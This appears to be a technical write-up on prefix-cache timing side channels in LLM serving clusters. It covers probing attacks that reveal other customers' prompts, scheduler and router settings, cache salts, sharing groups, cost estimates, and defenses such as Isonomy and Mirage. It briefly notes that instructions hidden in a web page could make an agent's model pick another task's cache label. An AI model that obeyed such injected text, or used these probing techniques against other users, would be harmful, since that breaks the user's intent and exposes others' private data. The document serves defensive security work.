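In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao asked whether customers of real services could detect such effects. They define load visibility as the extent to which clients can detect the work a service does for someone else's request, measured as their advantage, between 0 and 1, in telling whether that request ran.

Load visibility limits what requests behind a probe can reveal:

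advantage from other requests ≤ load visibility of a hit + load visibility of a miss

If a hit and a miss each leave other requests looking almost the same as they would if the probe had never been sent, then those requests must also look similar whether the probe hits or misses. This holds for any queue or scheduling rule.

A client can therefore test for the leak without producing a single cache hit. Sun and Xiao sent either a very long prompt of random text or one of only 64 tokens, chosen at random, and surrounded it with short requests of their own. They then checked whether the short requests' response times revealed which prompt they had sent. They tested one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini. The table gives 95% upper bounds on the advantage:

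| Service | Length of the long prompt | From one short request | From 20 short requests combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 131,000 tokens | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| OpenAI | 98,000 tokens | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Gemini | 98,000 tokens | 0.035 | 0.148 |

All of these values are within the noise bounds for their sample sizes, so the test detected no effect. As a control, the long prompt's own response time was used to distinguish it from the short prompt, with an advantage ranging from 0.76 to more than 0.99. The services had therefore done measurable extra work, but it wasn't detectable from the other requests.

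The two columns of results don't rule out a leak equally well. Doubling the largest value for one short request gives an upper limit of 0.074 on the advantage from a real hit. For the combined requests, the same calculation gives 0.10 for Anthropic but 0.30 for Gemini, so the test could have missed a moderate leak in Gemini even though it found none. These limits also assume that a hit or miss takes the same route as the long prompt and requires no more computation.

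Sun and Xiao repeated the test on OpenAI and Gemini with more trials but with prompts of only about 16,000 tokens. On OpenAI, even the long prompt's own response time gave an advantage of only 0.115, so the null result for the other requests is weak evidence. They also began all the requests in a test with the same cached text, to make the services more likely to send them to the same machine. They found no effect there either, though the bound for one request on OpenAI was looser, at 0.129.

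### Why the two results are compatible

The laboratory attack shows how an engine's work on one request affects others in the same queue. In the commercial test, ordinary clients of three services didn't detect even a much larger amount of work. In the main laboratory tests, every request went to the only replica, the queue was short enough to keep the attacker's requests close together, and the response times were precise enough to distinguish one step from the next. Clients of a commercial service control none of these conditions, and if their requests share a machine with the long prompt, it is usually by chance.

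Response times were also much noisier. On Anthropic's service, those for short requests sent together typically varied by 100 to 190 milliseconds, and the replies came back in nearly random order. That much variation could hide a 68-millisecond shift. Sun and Xiao can't say how much of the result is due to noise and how much to requests landing on different machines, because they couldn't see inside the services.

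The commercial test covers only the models, request patterns and statistics tried. It compares averages and individual response times, but doesn't look for step boundaries as the laboratory attack does. An attacker who got requests routed to the right machine, or who waited for an unusually quiet moment, might do better. The test also doesn't cover leakage through the probe's own response time, which can reveal a cache hit even when the attacker can't detect load.

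A company that runs two or four replicas for several customers has a setup more like the laboratory's than like these commercial services. A few requests are enough to reach every replica, and the network between client and server may add very little noise. Such a company can't infer from the commercial results that its own load is hidden.

### Settings to choose

**Each replica should serve requests in order of arrival.** In SGLang, operators should set `--schedule-policy fcfs` explicitly, because the default has changed before and an older installation may still use longest prefix match. An operator who wants to keep longest-prefix scheduling should limit it to requests whose senders trust one another. A cache salt can do this if the scheduler applies it before measuring the match, because text from senders outside that group then never counts toward the match.

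**The router may have a second queue to check.** NVIDIA's *Deficit Round Robin Queue Scheduling* describes how to sort requests in Dynamo's router queue into classes that are served in turn. The sample configuration puts requests with fewer than 3,072 uncached tokens in one class and the rest in another, and orders requests differently within each. Bob's 5,100-token probe would join the first class on a hit and the second on a miss, so Alice's text would affect the probe's place in line before it reached any replica. For customers who don't trust one another, a single class served in order of arrival is safer.

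**Priorities should not depend on cached text.** SGLang's priority scheduling is off by default. An operator who turns it on should set each request's priority by the customer's service level or the type of job. Cached text reduces the work a request has left, so favoring requests with less work left would again let the serving order reveal what is cached.

**Burst limits help, but they aren't enough on their own.** The attack on queued requests requires several requests sent close together. A per-second limit restricts this more than a per-minute limit, which may let a client send its whole allowance within a fraction of a second. But an attacker can still divide the requests among a few accounts, and a strict limit also affects customers who send legitimate batches.

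**Hybrid models need separate tests** because they can leak prompts in a way that changing the queue order doesn't fix. These models combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of a key and value for every token. Sun and Xiao found that when vLLM ran one such model, Qwen3.5-9B, it ended a processing step early at the point where another account's cached prefix ended, so that it could save the summary there. The request took 11 to 25 milliseconds longer even when it reused nothing, and that delay revealed the other account's text every time.

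When a replica serves requests in arrival order, any cache hit between customers still speeds up the requests queued behind it. If clients of the cluster can detect one another's load, the operator should give each group of customers who trust one another its own salt, as Sun and Xiao recommend in *Where the Savings Go*. Different groups then share no cache hits that could speed up other requests. If a load-visibility test finds nothing under realistic conditions, including quiet hours, the operator can concentrate on what a probe's own response reveals.

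## Decide whose cached text may steer a request

Every cluster with a prefix cache has a rule about whose cached text can affect a new request, even if nobody chose it. The engine applies such a rule when it checks which keys and values the request may reuse, and the router applies one when it compares replicas. A sharing group is a set of requests whose cached text may affect both reuse and routing for one another. The main design choice is how large to make these groups.

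For a cluster that serves separate companies, one group per customer account is a sensible starting point. It stops customers from confirming each other's prompts and usually keeps most of the compute savings. Accounts whose users don't trust one another need smaller groups.

### The options, from least to most isolated

The table assumes that the engine and the router use the same groups.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can learn from cached text | Reuse lost |
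|---|---|---|
| One group, cache-aware routing | Whether anyone recently sent a guessed text | None |
| One group, cache-blind routing | The same, but fewer probes find the text | Much of it, even within a conversation |
| One group per account | Nothing about other accounts, but users of the same account can probe one another | Text that several accounts send |
| One group per user or conversation | Nothing about other users or conversations | Also text that an account's users or conversations have in common |
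| Replicas reserved for one tenant | Nothing about other tenants, even from queues | Text that several tenants send, plus spare capacity |
| A fresh salt for every request | Nothing | All of it |

**Cache-blind routing** doesn't isolate customers from each other, because a request that reaches the server holding another customer's cached text by chance can still get a cache hit. It makes sense mainly as a stopgap for an engine that can't keep customers' caches separate.

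**One group per account** protects against outsiders. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao gave each account its own salt and probed from a different account. No probe reported cached tokens, and the timing results stayed within the noise bound. When they probed from the victim's own account for a 7,168-token prefix the victim had sent, 1,666 of 1,701 probes reported cached tokens. An attacker inside the account, using only timings, picked the right text from eight candidates in 28% of trials, compared with 12.5% by chance.

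**One group per user or conversation** deals with that attacker. A group per user still reuses the cache when someone pastes the same document into two chats. A group per conversation also protects a user's conversations from each other, which matters if an agent reads untrusted web pages in one of them. But smaller groups have a drawback if they can still include an insider. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker can infer more from a hit about who sent the text when few people share the cache. In a group of five employees, only four people besides the attacker could have sent it.

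**Reserved replicas** also keep other tenants' requests out of the tenant's queue, which no salt can do. However, they leave hardware idle, because each tenant needs enough replicas for its own busiest hour. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect across geographical regions, finding that reserving enough GPUs for the combined peak of five regions cost 40.5% less than reserving for each region's own peak. Tenants in one time zone tend to be busy at the same hours, so they would probably gain less from pooling. Reserved replicas suit a tenant large enough to keep them busy.

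**A fresh salt for every request** prevents the router from matching cached text, so it places requests by load alone. On a mostly conversational workload, Sun and Xiao found that this reduced throughput to 38% of the unprotected level and added 1.2 to 3.8 seconds to the 90th-percentile time to first token. That slowdown is too large for a whole cluster, but an operator can still use fresh salts for a few highly sensitive requests.

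### Use the same boundary in the engine and the router

Cache salts began as an engine feature. The developer dr75 proposed them for vLLM as a simple way to separate cache reuse by group. In August 2025, chang-l (2025) submitted similar code for NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM engine that mixes an optional salt into the key of a prompt's first block. Neither change gives a separate router information about which entries to ignore.

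If only the engine has the salt, the router can choose a replica for cached text that the request can't use. In the earlier example with replicas A and B, suppose the request comes from Bob and the 7,000 matching tokens at A belong to Alice. The router counts the match and picks A, but the engine there can't reuse those tokens because Bob's salt is different. Bob's answer has to wait for 14,000 tokens of work, 6,000 already pending and 8,000 of his own, instead of 9,000 at B.

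Bob gets worse service and also learns something about Alice's prompt. If Alice hadn't sent the text, the router would have picked B and his reply would have come about 0.4 seconds sooner at L40S GPU speeds. The salt has removed the fast reply, but the slow one still depends on what Alice sent.

Sun and Xiao tested something close to this arrangement when they rebuilt the defense from *CacheSolidarity*. A stranger's probe could reuse a common 512-token template but had to recompute the victim's 7,168 tokens. The router still matched the whole text, so the victim's prompt still affected where the probe went. On two replicas under steady load, they couldn't detect a leak. Queueing revealed little because most misses went to the victim's replica too. The victim's long request had pushed other traffic onto the second replica, so the victim's replica was often less busy by the time the probe arrived.

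The result was different in the earlier test where an idle second replica rejoined the cluster. The engine hid the time saved by cache hits between customers, but the router still matched everyone's text. In further runs, probes sent just as the replica returned had an advantage of 0.39, while probes sent 0.2 seconds earlier, when only the victim's replica was available, had an advantage of 0.06. Sun and Xiao didn't test a salted engine there, so the size of its leak is unknown, but the same difference in queues would exist. Autoscaling creates the same situation whenever it adds a replica.

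The opposite mistake is to separate customers in the router but leave the engine's cache shared. The router then stops steering Bob's requests toward Alice's text, but he still gets a cache hit whenever load balancing sends his request to her replica. In the *CacheSolidarity* test, 73% of probes went to the victim's replica even when the victim hadn't sent the text.

Sun and Xiao prove that protecting the timing on each replica protects the whole cluster if each of the router's decisions about a request depends only on information that would be the same whether or not the hidden text was cached. Current load and the cache entries of the request's own sharing group meet this condition, so a router can use them. Their gateway therefore records each replica's cache by sharing group and scores a request only on what its group may see.

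How to add the boundary depends on the index:

- **Indexes of block keys.** A router such as llm-d's has to derive the same keys as the engine. If the engine reports salted keys and the router derives unsalted ones, it finds no matches and customers lose their savings. If an index replaces the reported keys with its own and drops the salt, the router matches text between customers. The first fault soon shows up as a low hit rate, but the second can go unnoticed. NVIDIA already includes the name of a LoRA adapter in Dynamo's block hashes, and a group label can work in the same way.
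- **Indexes of text.** In an index like Ray's, a salt in a separate field isn't part of the recorded text, so the operator needs a separate index for each group, or has to put the group's label in front of the text that the index stores.
- **Hashes of the prompt.** A router can choose a replica by applying a fixed hash function to the prompt's opening. The same text then goes to the same replica whether or not anyone has sent it before, so its placement reveals nothing. With an unsalted engine this is dangerous, because it takes every correct guess straight to the holder. With a salted engine it is safe as long as the hash alone decides. Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DualMap*, use two hashes to pick two candidate replicas, but then choose between them by cached text and load. That second choice needs the group boundary.

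### What it is worth to return requests to their cache

Before choosing a boundary, an operator should check that cache-aware routing helps. The strongest case for it is Cheng's test at Meta, in which the CacheRoute router served 93% of prompt tokens from cache instead of 64%. CacheRoute handled 176 requests per second while keeping the 99th-percentile time to first token within 3.5 seconds. Under the same limit, the best of five other routers handled 76 and the cache-blind one 42. When the limit was loosened to 5 seconds, CacheRoute handled 1.3 times as many requests per second as the best alternative, down from 2.3 times.

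CacheRoute gets this result without looking at anyone's text. It regularly estimates how many requests each business sends, then assigns each of the busiest businesses, largest first, to the replica with the least expected load. Each request from the other businesses goes to the less busy of two sampled replicas. Building the assignment table for 128,824 businesses took 345 milliseconds. Rebuilding it too often is a mistake, because a new table moved 94.5% of the assignments and cut the hit rate by 13.6 percentage points until the caches filled again.

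Cheng designed this kind of router for speed, but it also helps security. It looks up Bob's company instead of his prompt, so Alice's text can't attract his request. The two companies may still share a replica by chance, and would then keep sharing it until the next table. All of Bob's probes would reach Alice's cache, so the engine still needs a salt.

Cheng also reports two workloads on a 32-billion-parameter model where keeping businesses on fixed replicas didn't increase capacity. In one, the hit rate rose only from 1.1% to 11.8%, and the cluster handled between half and two thirds of the load it could handle with cache-blind routing. In the other, the hit rate rose from 0.8% to 8.5% and capacity was the same. In both cases, the uneven load reduced capacity by at least as much as the extra hits increased it.

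Cheng therefore recommends a shadow replay, which sends a copy of real traffic through the new routing without returning the answers to users. The operator compares hit rates, load and latency at two traffic levels, one below the cluster's limit and one close to it, and switches only if latency or capacity improves. Otherwise, the operator keeps cache-blind routing, which is simpler and reveals less information.

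*A Year in LLM Serving* replays traffic from ordinary users, rather than businesses, in a simulation of two models on 5 to 20 replicas under four routing rules. With rotation or least-loaded routing, hit rates stayed low however much memory each replica had, because conversations rarely returned to the replica that held them. A router that looked for the longest match came close to the hit rate of a single large cache. Pinning each user to one replica also brought conversations back to their cache, but it limited heavy users to one replica's memory and made the load imbalance orders of magnitude larger.

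All of those savings came from reuse by the same user. The trace contains no prompts, so the simulation reconstructs conversations by linking a request to an earlier one from the same user and model if the earlier prompt and answer would fit inside the new prompt. A router with a separate index for each user would have found all of these matches. Because the simulation never links requests from different users, it can't measure what sharing between them would have added. The paper justifies this restriction with an earlier study that found hits between users to be rare.

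### How much of the saving crosses between customers

Sun and Xiao built a workload of 40,000 requests, of which 59% continue a conversation, 10% start one, 20% ask about a document that other accounts also use, and 10% contain fresh text. In this workload, 89% of the reusable tokens came from the same conversation as the request. Giving each account its own group lowered the share of tokens served from cache only slightly, from 61.8% to 59.7%, and the cluster kept 94.5% of the throughput it had without this protection.

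Those proportions result from how the researchers designed the workload, so they don't describe any particular service. When the researchers shifted reuse from conversations to documents shared by several accounts, isolation by account kept only 80.2% of the throughput. They also replayed a public trace of conversations from Mooncake, the serving system behind the Kimi chatbot. The trace has no account labels, so they counted every hit as if it came from another account, and isolation kept 72% of the throughput. This is a worst case, since many of those hits must have come from people continuing their own conversations.

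Real prompts also overlap mostly within a user's own history. Xia and colleagues measured the similarity of two prompts as the length of their shared opening divided by the length of the shorter prompt. In two public collections of chats, prompts from the same user were 2.47 times (ChatBot Arena) and 7.60 times (WildChat) as similar as prompts from different users.

They also compared a router that ignores overlap between users, assigning each user to a replica by hashing the user's ID, with an ideal router that knows the contents of every cache. When users' prompts had openings in common, the hashing router's hit rate was 16.49% lower. This loss comes from routing rather than isolation, because users who landed on the same replica could still reuse each other's text. Salts would have prevented that reuse too, so the loss from isolating users in the same scenario could be larger.

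The result is very different for coding agents and similar tools, which start every request with the same long instructions. Sun and colleagues put one of five public agent prompts, each about 1,600 to 8,500 tokens long, before each of 5,713 WildChat requests and replayed them. They priced cached tokens at a tenth of the normal rate and cache writes at 1.25 times the normal rate. Separating customers completely made the traffic 2.29 to 3.14 times as expensive. An operator can't assume that either 94.5% or these multiples are typical, and needs a figure from the service's own logs.

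### Estimate the loss from a service's own traffic

On a busy prefill cluster, throughput depends mainly on how many prompt tokens the replicas have to compute. The share of throughput that survives a new boundary is therefore roughly:

throughput kept = (1 − cached share now) / (1 − cached share with the boundary)

The results from *Isonomy* provide a check:

| Workload | Cached, one group | Cached, by account | Kept, by the formula | Kept, measured |
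|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly conversations | 61.8% | 59.7% | 0.948 | 0.945 |
| More shared documents | 56.8% | 46.1% | 0.801 | 0.802 |
| Mooncake trace | 28.8% | 0% | 0.712 | 0.720 |

Sun and Xiao didn't directly measure the effect of giving each conversation its own salt, but the formula also allows a guess at it. If 89% of the cached tokens in the first workload came from the same conversation, these salts would leave about 55% of tokens cached and keep about 85% of the throughput.

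To apply the formula, an operator needs a log of each request's time, account, conversation and block hashes, but not the prompt itself. Replaying the log in order shows, for each block, whether anyone had already sent it within the cache's lifetime and whether the same account or conversation had. The hashes should be keyed and the log kept only briefly, because anyone who can compute the hashes can use the log to confirm guesses about prompts.

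Suppose a day's traffic contains 100 million prompt tokens and keeps 20 replicas busy with prefill. The replay gives these results:

| Boundary | Tokens from cache | Tokens to compute | Throughput kept | Replicas needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 million | 40 million | 1.00 | 20 |
| Account | 54 million | 46 million | 0.87 | 23 |
| Conversation | 48 million | 52 million | 0.77 | 26 |
| Every request | 0 | 100 million | 0.40 | 50 |

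The operator can now compare the price of three extra replicas with the risk that one customer confirms another's prompt.

Losing cache hits raises computation by a larger proportion when the hit rate is high. If the rate falls from 30% to 25%, computation rises by about 7%, but if it falls from 90% to 85%, computation rises by half. An operator with a high hit rate should therefore do this calculation before tightening a boundary.

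A replay that assumes unlimited memory will overstate how much reuse the real cluster gets. Sun and Xiao simulated a very large cluster and found that 76% of prompt tokens were reusable, which should have allowed about four times the throughput of a cluster without reuse. Even unprotected sharing reached only about 2.1 times, largely because the router often chose a less busy replica or one with a shorter match. The replay's figure for "no boundary" should therefore agree with the cached-token counts that the engines report. If it is higher, the replay needs a shorter cache lifetime or a memory limit.

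Isolation also creates more copies of the same text, which push other text out of memory, so a replay with a memory limit is better in any case. The formula can also underestimate throughput. In runs where probes made up about half of the computation, it predicted that a fresh salt for every request would keep 50% of the throughput on two replicas and 63% on eight, but the measured values were 60% and 70%.

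Below saturation, users notice the loss as delay. Isolation by account added only 0.01 to 0.15 seconds to the 90th-percentile time to first token on the conversation workload. On the workload with more shared documents, queues started to build at 70% of the request rate that saturated the unprotected cluster. If a service has enough spare capacity, the change may have little effect until its busiest hour.

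### Let everyone share public templates

Much of the reuse between customers involves text that isn't secret, such as a public agent's instructions and tool descriptions. Customers can keep sharing this text if the salt starts at the first private token. In the replay by Sun and colleagues, this split exposed no private tokens between customers. It cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than sharing everything, compared with more than twice as much without the split.

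The boundary between shared and salted text has to fall between cache blocks. With blocks of 16 tokens, a public template of 4,005 tokens fills 250 blocks and leaves 5 tokens for the next. That block also holds the first 11 private tokens, so it needs the salt, and only the first 4,000 tokens are safe to share. vLLM and TensorRT-LLM add the salt at the first block, so requests with different salts can't share the template either. To share the template and still separate the private text, an operator needs an engine that can add the salt later in the prompt.

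The operator should also use a list of registered templates to decide what counts as public, not how many customers send the same text. Sun and colleagues treat everything else as private by default, including retrieved documents, tool output, stored memories and instructions written for one user. This still leaves a lot to share, since 15 of the 17 public agent prompts they examined contained nothing that changed from run to run, and in the other two the first changing value came more than 98% of the way through.

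A popular template doesn't need cache-aware routing, because every replica soon has a copy. Yuan and colleagues note that if m requests with the same prefix all go to one replica, the hit rate is 1 − 1/m, since only the first request misses. With two replicas it is 1 − 2/m. Extending the pattern to c copies gives:

hit rate for the template = 1 − c/m

Suppose 500 accounts use a 4,000-token template in 10,000 requests before it expires. With a shared copy on each of eight replicas, eight requests miss and 99.9% hit. The copies take up 32,000 tokens of cache memory. If each account has its own salt and stays on one replica, 500 requests miss and the hit rate is still 95%, but the copies take up 2 million tokens. Eight of the L40S replicas from *Isonomy* can hold fewer than 1.2 million tokens in total, so they would evict many copies and the hit rate would fall below 95%. For short templates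 and few accounts, the duplicates take up little memory, and a simple salt for each account is easier to get right.

Cheng's workload had this structure, with prompts that averaged 1,200 tokens and about 90% of each prompt coming before the user's current message. Most of that text did not help the router choose a replica, because every replica already had the global template cached and a block of retrieved examples changed in 67% of consecutive requests. Only the context for each business, about 180 tokens, was worth routing on, and it belonged to one customer.

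### Pass the boundary down when one account hides many users

When a product sends all its users' requests through one API key, the engine can't use the key to separate those users. Only the product's server has a record of who is logged in, so it has to attach a group label to each request. Every later layer has to keep the label until the router and the engine have both used it.

Sun and colleagues describe how a relay can create such labels. The relay combines the customer's identity with the model, the provider and a policy version, hashes them with a secret key, and uses the first 128 bits of the result as the label. Customers can't work out one another's labels without the key, and the relay ignores any label that a client supplies. If it can't create a valid label, it rejects the request.

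Sun and colleagues tested this with NewAPI, an open-source gateway, in front of OpenAI's service. When two customers had the same label, one could read cache entries created by the other in all three trials. The same happened when a client copied the other's label. When the relay derived the labels, neither customer read the other's entries in three trials, and customers still reused their own text every time. They consider this a mitigation, not a guarantee, because OpenAI offers the field to help group requests and doesn't promise that it controls access.

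A label can also be lost as a request is forwarded. In Sub2API, another open-source gateway, the code path for one provider created a separate label for each customer, but a more general path forwarded a shared label, which let customers read each other's cache entries. When the researchers connected two relays in a row, the second could overwrite the first one's label and undo its protection. Retries and fallback routes need the same scrutiny as the normal path, because a request that fails on a route with separate labels may succeed on one with a shared label.

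Adding more provider keys is no substitute. Three of the five gateways tested choose a key again for every request, so over time one customer's text ends up in the cache behind every key. Giving each customer a separate provider account or workspace works, but providers limit how many are available. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces in an organization, and OpenAI doesn't sell additional organizations through self-service. A relay with more customers than accounts or workspaces has to rely on labels or decide which customers will share a cache.

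The software that runs an agent should set the label, because instructions hidden in a web page could make the model choose another task's label. Sun and Xiao suggest a safer default where each request forms its own group unless it names a larger one within its account. Group names apply only within an account, so someone in another account who uses the same name doesn't join the group. Giving each task its own group lets an agent reuse its growing context from step to step and stops a second task that reads untrusted material from testing guesses about the first. If requests in different groups reuse each other's cached work, the cluster has to hide those cache hits from clients.

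## Hide cache hits across the whole cluster

With separate sharing groups, each group must compute and store its own cache entries for text that other groups have already sent. An operator whose customers share a lot of text may prefer to keep one cache for everyone and disguise the hits. When Bob sends Alice's draft, the cluster reuses the cached keys and values, but the gateway, which routes requests and returns the answers, holds Bob's first token until a miss would have produced it. The GPU can still spend the time it saved on other requests. On a cluster, this hides the hit only if the delay matches a miss on the replica where the miss would have run.

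### Why hiding a hit on its own replica can fail

Take the earlier example of an 8,000-token request. Replica A has cached 7,000 of those tokens for Alice and has 6,000 tokens of other work pending. Replica B has no match and 1,000 tokens pending. With a weight of 1, the router sends Bob's probe to A if Alice has sent the text and to B if she hasn't. If each replica computes 10 tokens per millisecond, Bob sees these times:

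| Case | Replica | Tokens computed or waited for | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sent the text, no defense | A | 6,000 + 1,000 | 700 ms |
| Alice sent the text, delayed like a miss on A | A | 6,000 + 8,000 | 1,400 ms |
| Alice didn't send the text | B | 1,000 + 8,000 | 900 ms |

The delay makes the hit take as long as a miss on A, but a miss would have gone to B. The difference Bob can measure grows from 200 to 500 milliseconds.

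In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao built and tested a defense of this kind to represent designs that ignore routing. It estimates how long a miss would have taken on the replica where the request runs, and holds the first token until that time has passed. For 7,168-token hits, the upper bound on the advantage was 0.043 on one replica and 0.075 on two under steady load. Both are within the noise bounds, which ranged from 0.082 to 0.116 in this group of tests. Only 29% of the probes for cached text went to a different replica from the one a miss would have used, so basing the estimate on the wrong replica rarely mattered.

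They then made the second replica leave and rejoin the cluster every five seconds. The router stopped using it for three seconds of each cycle, so the victim's request always ran on the first replica. The attacker probed just as the second replica returned nearly idle, while the cluster had only two to five requests in progress. A miss now tended to go to the idle replica and a hit to the busier one. The upper bound rose to 0.433, compared with a noise bound of 0.116.

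An operator who tested this defense only under steady load would have approved it, although autoscaling and restarts regularly add idle replicas.

### What CacheSolidarity and Mirage leave exposed

*CacheSolidarity* limits how far users can reuse each other's cached text. It records which user created each cached block. When a second user reuses a block, the system flags it, and from then on users can't continue past that block into text that someone else created. For example, once two users have started their prompts with the same template, the system flags the template's last block. Other users can still reuse the template, but if their prompts continue with the same text as another user's, the system has to compute that text again. Compared with a separate cache for each user, the system reused up to 70% more cached text and cut latency by up to 30%.

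In the rebuilt version that Sun and Xiao tested behind a router, the victim's text still affected where a stranger's probe went. The router sent 98% of probes to the victim's replica when the victim had sent the text and 73% when the victim hadn't. But under steady load they found no timing leak, with an upper bound of 0.052.

That average includes many probes that would have joined the same queue whether they hit or missed. Among the probes that would have run on the other replica after a miss, the upper bound was 0.157. The noise bound for this smaller sample was 0.172, so the test could have missed a moderate leak. Sun and Xiao didn't run CacheSolidarity with a joining replica.

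CacheSolidarity has a larger gap before anyone sets a flag, because if Bob is the first stranger to send Alice's draft, he can reuse the cache for all of it. The paper acknowledges this case and estimates that an attacker could recover a secret on the first try in 3.24% of prompts. But its simulated attacker had to guess the missing details with a language model, whereas Bob already has the document.

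The flags can leak information too, because they depend on what earlier users sent. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao ran the published CacheSolidarity code on one replica. They detected the first hit between customers with an advantage of about 0.98, and the effect of the flags with one of 0.97 to 0.98. The code also left old flags in place when it reused a block's memory, which cut off unrelated hits at random. Sun and Xiao fixed this before measuring the flags.

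*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the whole cache shared and delays replies only when a user appears to be guessing. Its gateway counts how many different continuations each user has tried after a sensitive prefix. By default, the first is not delayed. If the user quickly tries another, the gateway holds the replies until nearly all cache misses of that length would have finished, then delays the rest of each answer by the same amount. The count decays over time, so a user who has made two quick tries gets another without delay after about 138 seconds of inactivity.

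On a single server running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median time to first token for a sensitive prompt was 150 milliseconds on a first visit and 418 milliseconds during an attack. The success rates of three published attacks fell to 0.4% or less, including one that had succeeded up to 92% of the time.

These attacks reconstruct unknown text, which takes many guesses. Yan and Zhang argue that one undelayed guess is acceptable because it succeeds no more often than the attacker's best guess without timing information. Allowing one guess still protects a long random secret, but Bob wants to know whether Alice sent a particular document, and he can find out with one undelayed probe. An operator can set the allowance to zero, but then a legitimate first visit also takes 417 milliseconds.

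In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao applied Mirage's delays to recorded timings from their two-replica cluster. For 7,168-token hits, the upper bound was 0.029 for delayed probes, which is within the noise bound of 0.042. It was 0.257 for each account's first probe, which was not delayed. Delaying every prefix would have added 1.60 seconds to the average request. Sun and Xiao had to choose some of Mirage's settings themselves, and because they replayed recorded timings, they couldn't measure how users would change their behavior in response to the delays.

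Simpler delays either slowed replies substantially or left higher upper bounds. Holding every reply for at least four seconds after its request arrived brought all the upper bounds down to 0.10 or less, but added 1.78 seconds on average. Adjusting the delay to the current load reduced this to 0.83 seconds. Rules that delayed only hits never brought the bounds below 0.124. Some held short hits until after a miss would have finished, which raised the upper bound to between 0.41 and 0.50.

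### How Isonomy chooses the delay

Isonomy, the system that Sun and Xiao built on vLLM, works out where and when each request would have run as a miss. With its default of one sharing group per request, even the next turn of a conversation counts as a stranger. The gateway handles each request in three steps:

1. **Place the miss twin.** The gateway applies the cluster's usual routing rule, using only current load and cached text from the request's own group. The result is the replica where the miss twin would run.
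2. **Run the real request.** If another replica holds matching text from outside the group, the gateway can send the real request there. If the move wouldn't save enough time, it runs the request on the twin's replica.
3. **Release the first token.** The gateway holds the real first token until the twin's would have been ready. The reported token counts and the bill also follow the twin, because a discount would reveal the hit.

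In the example, Bob's group has nothing cached, so the router compares 14,000 tokens of work at A with 9,000 at B and places the twin on B. The router would make the same choice whether or not Alice had sent the draft. The real request runs on A and its first token is ready after 700 milliseconds, but Bob receives it after 900, as he would after a miss.

The gateway can't release a token before it exists, so it has to delay hits to match misses. Sun and Xiao prove that misses need no extra delay if the gateway has the exact distributions of ready times for hits and misses, and misses are slower at every percentile. In practice, the exact time the skipped work would have taken is unknown, and Isonomy has two modes that handle this differently.

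### Prediction mode

In this mode, the gateway uses vLLM's scheduling rules to calculate which processing steps the twin would have joined. A formula then estimates each step's duration from the number of tokens and their positions in their prompts, since later tokens take more work. Over 65,876 steps on two L40S replicas, the errors had a standard deviation of 3.3 milliseconds. Corrections during operation reduced this to between 2.2 and 2.4 milliseconds.

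Small prediction errors matter if the gateway tries to copy the timing of misses exactly. Sun and Xiao estimate the attacker's advantage as about 0.4 times the average error divided by the spread of the errors. If the predictions are 4 milliseconds too early on average and the spread is 10 milliseconds, the advantage is about 0.16.

The gateway therefore uses a randomized gate. It draws a random time shortly after the twin's estimated ready time, and releases the first token then or when the token is ready, whichever is later. The same rule applies to hits and misses. If F is the share of misses that are ready by a given time, measured from their estimates, the probability that the gate has opened by then is:

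gate open = ε / (1 − F)

The gate opens no earlier than the time by which half of misses are ready, and no later than the time by which all but a share ε are ready. Sun and Xiao set ε to 0.01. If every hit is ready before the gate can open, the gate alone determines when hits leave. A miss leaves only once it is ready and the gate is open, so the share of misses released is F times the share of open gates:

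| Misses ready | Gates open | Hits released | Misses released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 98% | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The difference is one percentage point in every row, so no cutoff time gives an attacker an advantage above 0.01. This guarantee depends on a good estimate of F and on hits being ready in time.

A hit on another replica is the most likely to be late, because that replica's queue may be long. The gateway moves a request to use hidden text only if the match is at least 1,024 tokens and the request should finish before its twin by a safety margin. In the security tests, such moves still made 0.4% to 0.6% of probes for cached text ready more than 20 milliseconds late.

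### Execution mode

The execution mode uses real work to determine when the twin would have finished. It queues a virtual request on the twin's replica, which reserves room for the tokens that a hit skips. The replica fills this room with tokens from another waiting request, called a substitute, or with dummy tokens if no request fits. When the replica finishes the twin's last step, the gateway releases the real first token.

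A waiting request can be a substitute only if it has not started and is at least a full step's worth of work behind the original request. In the version that Sun and Xiao mainly tested, it must also be longer than the reserved room. A substitute has to compute its whole prompt, even the parts that are in the cache, because skipping them would change how long the steps take.

Suppose Carol has an 8,500-token request waiting that meets these conditions. Ignoring the boundaries between steps, Bob's probe would run as follows:

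| Time | Prediction mode | Execution mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The gateway places the twin on B and sends the probe to the back of A's queue | The gateway sends the probe to the front of A's queue and a virtual request for 8,000 tokens to B |
| 100 ms | B finishes its pending work and turns to other requests | A has Bob's first token, and B starts filling the reserved room with Carol's prompt |
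| 600 ms | A starts on Bob's 1,000 uncached tokens | B is still computing Carol's prompt |
| 700 ms | A has Bob's first token, and the gateway holds it | The gateway is still holding Bob's token |
| 900 ms | The twin's estimated time arrives, and the gate usually opens within tens of milliseconds | B reaches the end of the reserved room, and the gateway releases Bob's token |

If Alice hadn't sent the draft, B would have computed Bob's 8,000 tokens between 100 and 900 milliseconds, and he would have received his token at about the same time.

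The execution mode still depends on a prediction, because it uses another replica only if the probe is predicted to finish at least 500 milliseconds before its twin. Of the 22,513 requests it sent to another replica on this basis, only 14 finished later than their twins.

### Leakage in Isonomy's tests

Sun and Xiao put every request in its own group and repeated the single-probe tests on two, four and eight replicas. These are the 95% upper bounds on the advantage:

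| Mode | Length of the hit | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2,048 tokens | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Prediction | 7,168 tokens | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| Execution | 2,048 tokens | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Execution | 7,168 tokens | 0.021 | 0.051 | 0.027 |

All twelve are within their noise bounds, which range from 0.029 to 0.059. Without protection, the bounds for long hits were 0.186 to 0.249. Short hits were already hard to detect, so the results for long hits are better evidence that the defense works.

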